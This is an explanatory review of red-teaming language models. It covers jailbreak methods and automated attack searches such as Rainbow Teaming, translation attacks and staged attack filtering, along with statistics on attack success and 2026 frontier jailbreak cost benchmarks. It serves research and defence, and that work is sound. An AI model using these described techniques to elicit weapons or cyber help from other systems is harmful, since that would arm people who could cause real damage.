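# Red-teaming language models for safety and for vulnerability discovery

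## What red-teaming is and the two purposes it serves

Red-teaming a language model means searching for inputs that make the model fail, to learn about the failures and repair them. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text in reply to text; chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. People red-team these models for two purposes. In safety testing, they test whether they can get a model to give harmful help that it should refuse, such as working instructions for a weapon. In vulnerability discovery, they look for systematic weaknesses in a model, or in the tests people set it, whether or not the content is harmful. For example, they may find that a model chooses a different answer to a biology exam question when someone shuffles the options.

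The main difference is what a tester must know before calling something a failure. A safety tester needs a rule for which requests the model should refuse. A tester who shuffles the options in an exam question needs to know only that the model should choose the same answer before and after the shuffle.

### From war games to chatbots

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colours in "red team" and "blue team" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. The US military was using the phrase "red team" by the 1960s, when analysts at the RAND Corporation, a think tank, ran simulations with the Soviet Union as red and the United States as blue. Even then, red teams did not always play an enemy. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, set up a red team and a blue team to explore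 which contractor should build an experimental aircraft. In September 2003 the Defense Science Board's report to the Pentagon, *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities*, still defined red teams broadly enough to include devil's advocates as well as mock adversaries.

Computer security adopted the adversarial part of this practice. The National Security Agency pioneered red teams in the 1980s to assess classified systems as an attacker would, and in the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" for much the same work. A red team in this tradition breaks into a system by whatever route works, then reports the route to the owner, who can close it.

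By 2022 language-model researchers had borrowed the term "red-teaming". *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang et al., 2022) used it for generating test cases that make a model behave harmfully. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) defined it as both probing a model for harmful outputs and updating the model to avoid them. In August 2023 the White House co-hosted a red-teaming competition at DEF CON, a hacker conference, where thousands of people signed up to test eight models. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the challenges ranged from exposing a fake credit card number to getting a model to confidently state a wrong answer to a maths problem, which breaks no safety rule.

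### Safety testing and its norm

Developers train their models to refuse some requests. A safety tester takes a request that the model should refuse, states it plainly, and then rewords it or surrounds it with other text until the model complies or the tester's budget runs out. A rewording that works is called a jailbreak. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that an evaluator judges to have produced the harmful output sought.

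When there are thousands of responses to read, the evaluator is often a judge, which is a language model or classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) that decides whether a response is harmful or which of two responses is safer. Developers also train guard models, which are classifiers that label prompts or responses as harmful. They use these to filter a chatbot's inputs and outputs, and researchers often use them as judges. A model can also make the opposite error by refusing a harmless request, which is called a false refusal or over-refusal. A model that refused everything would have an attack success rate (ASR) of zero but would be useless.

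All of these measures depend on someone's judgment of what is harmful. Ganguli and colleagues chose not to define the word, and instead had their red-teamers pick the more harmful of two responses. In *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023), Casper and colleagues made the definition a step in the process, after sampling the model's behavior and before attacking it. They wrote that red-teaming without this step resembles "searching for a vaguely described needle in a haystack full of different needles".

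Practitioners can find it hard to decide whether an attack has succeeded. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who build or reuse datasets for red-teaming. Two of them found it hard to say whether a model that supplies the lyrics of an Ed Sheeran song has violated copyright, and so whether to record a successful attack. One of the two had removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, because he disagreed with the labels. A third, working abroad, struggled with prompts about smoking cannabis because the law at home was different. Two testers who judge such cases differently could run the same attack on the same model and report different success rates.

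### Invariance tests

An invariance test edits an input in a way that should not affect the model's answer and counts a changed answer as a failure. When the edit shuffles exam options, the tester compares the content of the model's choices, not their letters. If the model chose "Paris" when it was option A, it should answer C after "Paris" moves to C.

The tester doesn't need an answer key. Suppose a multiple-choice question asks for the capital of France, and the model picks Paris before the tester shuffles the options and Lyon afterward. Only one option is right, so at least one of the model's answers is wrong. A pass is less informative, since a model that picks Lyon both times also passes.

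The idea comes from metamorphic testing in software engineering, where programmers check relations between a program's outputs instead of checking each output against a known answer. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, carried it over to language processing with CheckList, a method and software tool for behavioural testing, which looks only at what goes into a system and what comes out. Users of CheckList write small sets of easy labelled examples for one skill at a time, invariance tests, and tests in which the answer should move in a known direction. (Adding "You are lame." to a tweet aimed at an airline should not make the tweet look more positive.)

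Ribeiro and colleagues tested models that seemed ready for use. BERT and RoBERTa classified pairs of questions from the website Quora as duplicates or not with about 91% accuracy, beating the human score on that benchmark. When the testers swapped the order of the two questions, BERT changed its answer 4.4% of the time and RoBERTa 2.2%. A version of BERT trained for reading comprehension changed 9.8% of its answers when the testers added an irrelevant sentence to the passage. Google's commercial sentiment service changed 20.8% of its classifications when the testers replaced one place name with another.

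Those models are small and old, so the percentages don't show how current systems would perform. The method is still in use, though, and *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) adapts CheckList's edits to large language models. Some evidence also suggests that structured searching helps people find bugs. A Microsoft team that had already tested its sentiment product heavily found many unknown bugs in a session of about five hours with CheckList. In a small controlled study, with six people in each group and two hours each, participants who had CheckList's list of skills and its templates found 6.2 notable bugs on average, compared with 2.2 for those working unaided.

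Two of the weaknesses that such tests uncover are order sensitivity and distractibility. A model is order-sensitive if it changes its answer when the same material appears in a different order. Distractibility means that the answer changes when someone adds irrelevant text, called a distractor, to the input.

Somebody still has to judge whether an edit should matter, because some edits change the meaning. Shuffling the answer options makes nonsense of one that reads "both A and B", and swapping the names in "Is Sean hurting Ethan?" asks a different question. But a careful reader can usually settle such cases from the text alone, without checking a country's drug laws.

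### Shortcuts and social bias

CheckList also found signs of dataset bias in the data used to train the models. A dataset bias is a regularity that lets a model reach the expected answer without the ability the dataset was meant to test or teach. A rule that exploits such a regularity is called a shortcut. Ribeiro and colleagues suspected that shortcuts contributed to the Quora scores, because the pattern of failures made the models seem to rely too heavily on the names of people and places in the two questions. Ordinary testing tends to miss shortcuts because held-out test questions often contain the same regularities as the training questions.

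"Bias" also commonly means the unequal treatment of groups of people. The two meanings are easy to confuse because one error can fit both. Ribeiro and colleagues gave the reading-comprehension model sentences of the form "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who the doctor was. The model wrongly picked the man 89.1% of the time. With the sexes reversed, it wrongly picked the woman only 3.2% of the time. For "secretary" the pattern flipped, and the model wrongly picked the man in 4.0% of cases and the woman in 60.5%. These errors reflect a stereotype about women and men, but they also look like a shortcut, since the model could answer from the names and ignore the word "not". A model that matches place names also takes a shortcut, but that shortcut need not disadvantage anybody, so social bias needs a separate name.

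### Showing that a failure exists and estimating its rate

A single reproducible failure shows that a model can fail in that way. To estimate how often it does, a tester has to define a population of inputs, sample from it and count the failures. Safety testers usually start by looking for a single failure, because anyone who learns of a working attack can copy it. Testers doing vulnerability discovery usually want to estimate the failure rate. A single changed answer tells them little, because many models choose their words partly at random and may change an answer even when the input stays the same. Ribeiro and colleagues guarded against trivial changes by counting a failure only when the model's prediction changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1.

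Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much evidence each kind of result provides. Kaur works in the research arm of a security company, but the core of the argument is arithmetic that anyone can repeat. Suppose a model gives no harmful responses to 520 harmful prompts, the number in the popular AdvBench set. If its true rate of harm is one in a thousand, the chance of this result is 0.999^520, or about 59%. If the true rate is half that, the chance is 77%. The result is therefore only 0.77 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower, so someone who began undecided between the two should barely change their view. One harmful response among the 520 would be 1.54 times as likely under the higher rate, which is also weak evidence.

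The same 520 prompts are much better at distinguishing between rates of more common failures. Getting no harmful responses is about fourteen times as likely if the failure rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%. Even a single harmful response would favour the lower rate, because a model with a 1% rate should produce about five. For rates below about 1.4 in 100,000, Kaur calculates that getting no harmful responses to 100,000 prompts does not even halve the odds that the model has a given rate rather than half that rate.

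A single reproduced example comes close to settling whether a model can produce some output under any method of asking, while a series of failed attempts, however long, provides little evidence that it can't. If the chance of a false alarm is one in a hundred, the example multiplies the odds that the model can produce the output by a hundred. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that finding no risks does not mean that the risks are low. Similarly, when commercial models passed their simple fairness checks, Ribeiro and colleagues concluded only that the models were "not unfair enough to fail these simple tests".

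Kaur's figures for rates assume roughly independent prompts, but a practitioner interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues noticed that many AdvBench prompts differ only superficially. 520 of them therefore provide less evidence than the calculation assumes.

Safety testers now report attack success rates (ASRs) as well, and Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, object to how testers compare them. They argue that an ASR estimates a probability, which has no definite meaning until someone specifies the harmful goals, the attack conditions and the standard of success. If one attack scores 65% and another 40%, the first was judged successful more often in that experiment, but we can conclude that it is the better attack only if the two rates estimate comparable things. Kaur adds that a high ASR can be worthless as evidence about safety, because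 an attack that succeeds 90% of the time on both safe and unsafe models does not help distinguish them.

### The dispute over scope

Researchers disagree about how broadly to define red-teaming. Perez et al. and Ganguli et al. used the term for eliciting harmful output. That usage gives red-teamers a clear target and connects their work to something developers need to prevent, but it excludes most of what an intruder would try.

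In 2023, CSET argued that coaxing a chatbot into bad behaviour resembles stress testing more than a break-in, and that testing only with prompts misses model theft, poisoned training data and hidden triggers planted in the model. It wanted the term's security meaning restored alongside the safety one. Practitioners interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) already saw their work mainly in security terms, as standing in for malicious actors. Majumdar and colleagues want a still broader practice, closer to the devil's advocate of the Pentagon report, that thinks critically about a whole project, starting with whether it needs AI at all. They see looking for flaws in a finished model as only a small part of the job.

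Others count any adversarial search for failures as red-teaming. The 2023 US executive order on AI, no longer in force, defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", and its examples included unforeseen behaviour and limitations as well as harmful output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise describes red teams as looking for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse. Such broad definitions are vague, and CSET warned that if regulators treat "red-teaming" and "testing" as the same thing, a legal requirement to red-team could mean almost anything. Standards bodies may provide a common vocabulary. The scope of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*, a project registered in April 2025, includes definitions.

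In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) examined six public red-teaming exercises, most of them by AI companies, and 104 research papers. They found no agreement on purpose, method, team or reporting. Of the papers, 69 dealt only with risks whose definition people may dispute, such as hate speech, so disagreement over norms affects most of this literature. They worry that red-teaming, when offered as the answer to every concern about a model, verges on "security theater", a display of precaution that reassures without protecting. None of the six exercises led to a decision to withhold a model, and only half yielded public examples of the harmful behaviour found. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) makes the same criticism, arguing that a developer who can adjust the threats being tested can invoke red-teaming whenever the public grows anxious.

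The evidence better supports the criticism that companies disclose too little about red-teaming than the criticism that it is only for show. Feffer and colleagues could see only what companies had published, and in all six cases red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners, 20 of whom described red-teaming broadly, as a search through an immense space of possible prompts. The other two thought of it as detecting bad content, though one of them also counted getting a model to contradict itself as a success, which is a form of vulnerability discovery. All 22 had a background in computer science, 15 were doctoral students and only three worked in industry, so the result is weak evidence about company teams. One practitioner in *Organization Matters* described a team that kept to an assigned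 list of keywords rather than searching widely.

The broad usage has the clear advantage of including work that the researchers themselves would not call red-teaming. Many researchers who shuffle options or insert irrelevant text call their work robustness research; CheckList files its irrelevant-sentence test under "Robustness". But they deliberately construct inputs to make a model fail, and they publish the failures so that someone can fix them. A model that gets questions wrong on an ordinary exam has not been red-teamed in this sense, because nobody was looking for the failure. Robustness findings also matter directly to safety testers, because a judge that favours whichever of two responses comes first will give wrong safety scores, even if the norm behind the test is sound.

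## Early searches for harmful answers by people and by models

Two studies from 2022 set the pattern for much of the safety testing that followed. Ganguli and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, paid people to attack chatbots, while Perez and colleagues, most of them at Google's AI lab DeepMind, had a language model write the attacks. A difficulty in both studies was that the attackers, whether people or models, tended to repeat whatever worked.

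### Crowdworkers as attackers

The Anthropic researchers hired 324 people in the United States, nearly all through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks. The workers talked with an AI assistant about any topic they liked and tried to make it say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". At each turn they chose the more harmful of two responses, and at the end of the conversation they rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The researchers collected 38,961 attacks, about 35% of which succeeded by the workers' own ratings.

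The workers did not know which of twelve models they were talking to. The models came in three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). Each size had four versions:

- a plain language model, with one sample conversation to show it how an assistant talks;
- a prompted model, with 14 sample conversations in which the assistant was helpful, honest and harmless;
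- a model with rejection sampling, which wrote 16 responses and showed the worker only the two that a separate scoring model rated least harmful;
- a model that had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which here meant training it to write responses that the scoring model rated highly.

The researchers had trained the scoring model on the workers' choices between pairs of responses. They also used it to measure the results, giving each conversation the score of its most harmful response. By this measure, larger RLHF models were harder to attack, while the other three versions showed no trend with size. Models with rejection sampling were the most resistant, although at 52 billion parameters RLHF did equally well. Rejection sampling seemed to the researchers to work largely by making the assistant evasive. The prompted models were no more resistant than the plain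 ones, which surprised the researchers because prompting with the same sample conversations had made models less toxic in earlier tests with fixed inputs.

The result for RLHF is weaker than it looks because the researchers measured the same score that those models had been trained to raise. The workers' own ratings show no clear trend with model size for any version.

Those ratings have problems too, because people who had read the same conversation often disagreed about whether the attack had worked. Three reviewers reread a sample of 1,000 conversations and rated each attack's success. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.32 for the attacker and reviewers together on the five-point scale, and 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure. Leaving out the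 attacker raised it to 0.55.

The attacks were also less varied than one might expect from their number. About 50 workers made some 80% of them. Some workers filled in a template, asking for an insulting word for one group after another, which made sense because their pay depended on how many tasks they finished. Nobody asked for malicious computer code, although the models had learned from code. The researchers had kept their instructions vague to encourage creativity, and they acknowledged that mentioning code might have prompted such requests. Anthropic's own staff, testing informally, found that they could get harmful output from the RLHF model by asking it to play a malevolent character, but the published data contained no attacks of this type. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise lists a red team's make-up and instructions among the factors that can affect its findings.

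### A language model that writes the questions

Perez and colleagues wanted to avoid the cost of writing test cases by hand. Their method has three steps:

1. A language model writes a question. The researchers used Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, and at first simply had it continue a list of questions to ask someone.
2. The target, a chatbot built on the same model, replies.
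3. A classifier reads the exchange and flags the reply if it is offensive.

Half a million questions drew 18,444 offensive replies, a rate of 3.7%. The researchers then tried three ways of learning from the questions that had worked. In few-shot generation, they gave the question-writing model five earlier questions as examples, favouring those that had drawn offensive replies. In supervised learning, they trained the model on the successful questions. In reinforcement learning, they rewarded the model when its questions drew offensive replies and penalised it for drifting too far from its original way of writing.

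The table compares questions from these methods with questions that paid human adversaries wrote for an earlier dataset. Self-BLEU measures how much each question's wording overlaps with the others', so a lower score means more variety.

| Who wrote the questions | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Large model, no examples | 3.7% | 42.3 |
| Large model, few-shot | 7.7% | 44.3 |
| Large model, supervised learning | 8.7% | 49.8 |
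| Large model, reinforcement learning, strong penalty | 13.9% | 51.8 |
| Large model, reinforcement learning, medium penalty | 27.7% | 79.3 |
| Large model, reinforcement learning, weak penalty | 42.3% | 84.4 |
| Smaller model (7 billion parameters), best few-shot setting | 13.4% | 33.7 |
| Human adversaries | 11.7% | 48.5 |

The more often the large model's questions drew offensive replies, the less varied the questions were. With the weakest penalty, 78% of them contained the word "invisible", because asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible often drew an offensive reply. A developer who fixed that one weakness would have dealt with most of the offensive replies found by the most successful method.

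The smaller model found more failures than the human adversaries and asked more varied questions, so finding more failures doesn't always require giving up variety. But about 36% of its questions were themselves offensive, close to the share for the people. The large model's share ranged from 2% to 20%, depending on the method. An ordinary user could get an offensive reply to a polite question by accident, which makes it a different finding from an offensive reply to an insult.

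### Leaked text and unequal treatment

Perez and colleagues could use the same loop to look for other failures by changing what they checked for in the third step. They searched the half a million replies for any run of 13 words that also appeared in the training data, which required no judgment about what is offensive. They found such a run in 1,709 replies. In 821 of these, the run appeared only once in the training data, so a model can repeat text that it was rarely trained on.

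They also had the model write questions asking for phone numbers. Of the chatbot's 100,000 replies, 3,206 contained a phone number, and in one the chatbot gave a hospital's number as its own.

To look for unequal treatment, the researchers had the model write 10,000 names of groups of people and 100,000 questions with a blank for a group's name. They put different groups into the same questions and compared how often the replies were offensive. This resembles an invariance test, except that the failure is a difference between two rates, which no single reply can show. The chatbot was more often offensive about majority groups, such as white men, than about many minorities. The researchers traced this difference to the text that told the chatbot how to behave. Some of the model's suggestions were useless, such as "gnomes" as a group, so the researchers recommended that people check any bias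 found this way. They also had to correct their classifier, which had picked up a dataset bias that made it overestimate how offensive the opening line of a conversation was.

The first automated red-teaming loop therefore already did some vulnerability discovery, using a different check for each kind of failure.

### Rainbow Teaming and its archive

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, tackled the repetition directly by making variety part of the search. They adapted an evolutionary method called MAP-Elites, which keeps the best solution found so far for each of many categories. Their archive is a grid with ten kinds of risk, such as fraud or self-harm, along one side and ten styles of attack, such as role play or misspelling, along the other. Each of its 100 cells holds one prompt. The search repeats four steps:

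1. The program picks a prompt from the archive and a different cell for it to move to, favouring cells whose current prompts work badly.
2. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit the new cell's risk and style. If the result is too similar to the original, the program discards it.
3. The target model responds to the new prompt.
4. A judge compares this response with the one that the cell's current prompt drew. Whichever prompt drew the more harmful response gets the cell.

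The search builds every prompt from an earlier one, so a trick that works for one kind of harm can spread to others. Versions that wrote each prompt from scratch, or only rewrote prompts within their own cells, did worse.

After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the archive drew unsafe responses from Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, two of Meta's safety-trained models. The rate was 98% for Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, and at least about 90% for larger versions of Llama 2-chat, with up to 70 billion parameters. All of these models are now old.

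The 3.7% that Perez and colleagues began with covers every question their model wrote, while the 92% from Samvelyan and colleagues covers only 100 prompts selected from tens of thousands. The two rates therefore aren't comparable. The 92% means that the search found a working attack for nearly every combination of risk and style, not that a typical attack worked.

The search could also choose any harmful request within each category. When the researchers gave it 100 specific harmful behaviours to elicit, 1,000 prompts produced 66 successes across 41 behaviours according to one classifier, but only eight across seven according to another. It still beat PAIR, an automated method that refines attacks on one goal at a time.

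Samvelyan and colleagues then trained Llama 2-chat 7B to refuse 1,200 of the prompts they had found, and the success rate of 300 others fell from 92% to 0.3%. But when they ran the whole search again on the retrained model, 39% of the prompts in the new archive worked, so retesting with only the old prompts would have made the problem look nearly solved.

### Turning the search to wrong answers

The same researchers used Rainbow Teaming to look for trivia questions that Llama 2-chat 7B would get wrong. They changed the grid's dimensions to topic, question word ("who", "when" and so on) and length, and started from 256 questions in an existing trivia dataset.

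They also had to change the judge's task. In the safety search, the judge compares responses to two different prompts, which works because one response may be plainly more harmful than the other. It is much harder to say whether getting a ship's name wrong is worse than getting a date wrong. So the researchers also put each question to a larger model, Llama 2-chat 70B, and used its answer in place of an answer key. The judge decided whether the question was factual and whether the larger model's answer was better. If both were true, the question entered the archive with a score of 1. Otherwise, it entered only if its cell was empty, with a score of 0.1, as material for later rewriting.

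After 1,000 rounds, the search had filled 97% of the cells with an average score of 0.91, meaning the judge found that the smaller model failed on about nine questions in ten. When the program wrote every question from scratch, it filled 90% of the cells with an average score of 0.79. In one example, the smaller model named the ship in *Moby-Dick* as the USS Enterprise, while the larger one correctly named the Pequod.

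Unlike an invariance test, this search needs a source of correct answers, and the larger model it uses can be wrong. If both models get a question wrong in the same way, the search misses the failure. If the judge rates a wrong answer from the larger model above a correct one from the smaller model, the archive may record a failure that never happened. The method therefore identifies only questions on which a judge rates one model's answer above another's.

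### The cost of variety

Samvelyan and colleagues switched off the step that discards near copies to measure how much variety lowered their success rate. Without that step, success rose from 92% to 99%, but Self-BLEU, which measures similarity between prompts on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.42 to 0.79 because the same few effective prompts spread from cell to cell. Since a high success rate can come from finding the same weakness repeatedly, *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) recommends also tracking how varied the attacks are.

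Near-duplicate attacks matter little to a tester who only wants to show that a model can fail, but developers who plan to train the model on the results, or to build a guard model, need many different attacks. *CoFiBreak* (2026) describes automated attackers that achieve high success rates by producing near-duplicates, and warns that guard models trained on these attacks will miss other kinds. Its method rewards the attacker for using new strategies as well as for succeeding. The resulting attacker found 1.6 to 2.0 times as many successful strategies as the strongest rival method, and still reached a 98.8% success rate on AdvBench with ten attempts at each goal.

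Another experiment suggests that variety appears to reduce an attacker's success partly because of the tests people use. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), rewarding variety slightly lowered an attacker's success on the kinds of test it had trained on but raised it on unfamiliar ones. The reward was hard to use, though, and training collapsed with some settings. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) also tries to build variety into the model that writes the attacks, whereas Rainbow Teaming only stores varied prompts.

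### People compared with automated search

The 2022 studies suggested that people and programs find different things. Perez and colleagues listed the 100 phrases in the chatbot's replies that most strongly signalled offence, and 37 of them did not appear in the human adversaries' dataset. Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) report in *Building Safe GenAI Applications* a 2024 finding that human testers were far better than the automated methods of the time at attacks that unfold over several turns. That gap may have narrowed or closed since then, because researchers have built automated attackers for long conversations, such as CoFiBreak.

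The largest direct comparison of manual and automated attacks is *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, by Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025). They work for Dreadnode, a company that runs a free website of hacking puzzles, in which players might have to make a model reveal protected information. The data cover 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 puzzles. Users who automated at least part of their attack on a puzzle solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked entirely by hand. But on some puzzles that required creative reasoning, people who succeeded by hand were about five times faster.

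These figures don't show that a given person would do better by automating. Users chose their own methods, and those who can write a script to attack a model may be better attackers to begin with. Mulla and colleagues also identified automation partly by the number of requests, counting any session with more than 1,000 as automated. Fewer than 2% of individual attempts succeeded, so persistence alone could account for some of the difference. Users who combined manual and automated sessions solved 63.1% of their puzzles, compared with 76.9% for those who only automated. Many of the first group may have turned to automation because they were stuck, so their lower rate doesn't necessarily mean that human involvement hurts.

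*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) explains why human and automated attackers are hard to compare. Human attackers range from experts to beginners who submit the same thing repeatedly, so an average understates what a skilled person can do. Comparing by number of attempts is unfair to programs, which may make thousands in the time a person takes to make a few.

A small experiment in *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) avoids some of these problems by giving one automated system different sets of attacks. The system succeeded 75% of the time with methods that people devised and 78% with methods it proposed itself. It did better with both, although the paper reports that figure as 82% in one place and 86% in another. This fits the view in *Against The Achilles’ Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2025) that strategies found by hand can direct an automated search, and that people can draw new strategies from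 its results.

Several researchers think people have a more lasting advantage in noticing kinds of harm that nobody has listed. Chouldechova and colleagues call manual red-teaming critical for finding new types of attack, and *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) describes automation as lacking the sense of context needed to recognise real-world harm. Gaikwad (2026) makes the fullest case in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, arguing that automation wins comparisons because these cover only a fixed list of harms, and a program searching that list cannot find harms missing from it. Rainbow Teaming has this limit because people chose its ten risks and ten styles in advance.

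Gaikwad gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 75 harmful requests from HarmBench, both in English and machine-translated into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. None of the English requests drew an unsafe response, but 35 of the 375 translated ones did. A guard model labelled the responses and no native speakers checked them, so some of the 35 may be mislabelled.

The result shows the value of a person choosing where to search, but not that people must do the searching, so it supports a narrower claim than Gaikwad's. Once a person had thought of trying other languages, software translated the requests, submitted them and marked the answers, and every request came from an existing English list. A model can sometimes help choose where to search, too. Perez and colleagues had one suggest groups of people that the researchers might not have thought to test. Gaikwad proposes measuring how efficiently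 a method searches a given list of harms separately from how quickly it adds new kinds of harm to the list. The puzzle data measure only search efficiency.

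## Testing whether frontier models hold their refusals

The models in those studies are now old, and developers have since strengthened their safeguards. Four public tests from 2026 cover newer models, including the most capable ("frontier") ones. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) estimates what an attacker would have to spend to break a model's safeguards reliably. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt will break them. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a Safety Index that rewards models both for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. Scale's *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how the company scores the user's request separately from what the model supplied.

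| Test | Harms covered | Result given as | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timm and colleagues (FAR.AI) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, cyber | Dollars per reliable jailbreak | 4 flagship models, plus 3 earlier ones |
| Gray Swan | Chemical and biological weapons | Chance of a break in one attempt | 54 |
| Artificial Analysis | Widely condemned harms, such as weapons, cyberattacks and child abuse | Combined score | 56 |
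| Oathout and colleagues (Scale) | Cyber | Share of prompts that draw usable attack help | 6 |

All four organisations have a stake in the subject. FAR.AI is a nonprofit that works with developers. Its newsletter, *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025), reports that FAR.AI found critical weaknesses in OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4 and helped both companies address them. Newer models from the same two companies did best in its 2026 test, perhaps partly because their developers had already learned from these testers. Kahn's *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (2026) reports that Gray Swan helps Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test models before release. AI developers also sponsor prizes in Gray Swan's contests. Scale sells red-teaming to AI companies, other businesses and governments. Artificial Analysis worked with NVIDIA and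 Microsoft, which both make models, to draw up the list of risks that accompanies its index, and Gray Swan and Scale supported the work.

### The price of a reliable jailbreak

Timm and colleagues took 67 attack techniques, mostly adapted from published papers, code repositories and online forums, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. A program assembled 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together the other 500. The researchers also prepared 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields. To save money, they tested the attacks in three stages, separately for each model and field:

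1. They tried each attack on eight requests and kept it if it worked on at least half.
2. They tried the remaining attacks on 24 different requests, again keeping those that worked on at least half.
3. They ran the survivors on all 72 requests in the field.

The researchers called an attack a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in the final stage. A judge model decided whether each response complied, stayed on topic and contained enough of the harmful content. Checked against human labels for 600 responses, the judge missed 23.6% of the real successes and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes, so the true number of jailbreaks may be higher than the researchers report.

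| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The $58 and $278 are what the researchers spent on each model in the random search, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. An attacker needs only one, so Timm and colleagues also estimate the cost of finding the first:

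*cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried before one works × correction for near-duplicates*

The researchers imagine an attacker who first tries each candidate attack on eight requests and continues to about 103 only if at least half succeed. If one candidate in ten passes this first check, the attacker makes an average of 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per candidate instead of 103. Depending on the field, this attacker would pay $102 to $206 to break Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 to break Gemini 3.1 Pro. Without the first check, the attacker would pay $719 to $954 for Grok and $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini. These ranges exclude biology, where the researchers found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models.

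The correction for near-duplicates raises the estimated effort needed to break a model when the working attacks share most of their techniques, on the reasoning that ten variants of one idea expose a model less than ten different ideas do. But if an attacker draws candidates at random from a fixed pool, the expected number of draws depends only on how many candidates work, regardless of how similar they are. The correction makes more sense as an allowance for attackers whose own collection of attacks might not include the one idea that works.

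The $14,000 figure comes from a statistical rule for tests with no successes. If more than about three in every *N* attacks worked, *N* random attacks would have at least a 95% chance of including a success. After *N* failures, the researchers therefore assume that an attacker would have to try at least *N*/3 candidates on average. The resulting price is the same for all four models in biology, so it seems to reflect how much testing FAR.AI did and can't be used to tell whether Claude Fable 5 is stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also applies only to attacks like those in the pool.

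The ranking is more reliable than the prices. When the researchers varied their assumptions, the dollar figures changed several-fold, but Grok 4.5 remained the cheapest to break, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The prices cover only the fees for using the models and assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates one result by saying that $58 bought an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every field. The technical report requires success in only one field, and found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

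### From one attempt to fifty

Gray Swan collects attacks through public contests, runs them on each new model and keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. In its November 2026 results, a single attack had a 1.4% chance of getting OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to help with chemical weapons and a 2.9% chance of getting it to help with biological weapons. For Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, the figures were 5.7% and 6.2%.

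Because attackers can try again, a 1.4% chance of success per attempt can become a large chance overall. If each attempt has a chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For GPT-6.2 Astra on chemical weapons, fifty attempts would give 1 − 0.986^50, or about 51%. For Gemini 4 Neon, the chance would be about 95%.

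Real attempts aren't independent, though, so repeating a request can succeed much less often than independence would predict. 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a test by the evaluation company Arena. Arena took 735 harmful requests from real conversations and gave each one five times to 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models acted as agents, able to use tools as well as write text, in an environment cut off from the internet. On average, they complied in about 15% of runs. If attempts were independent, that rate would mean complying at least once in five tries with 56% of the requests, but the actual figure was 28.8%. The most compliant model, MiniMax's M3.1 Flash, complied in 44.2% of runs and at least once with 68.3% of the requests, compared with about 95% if attempts were independent.

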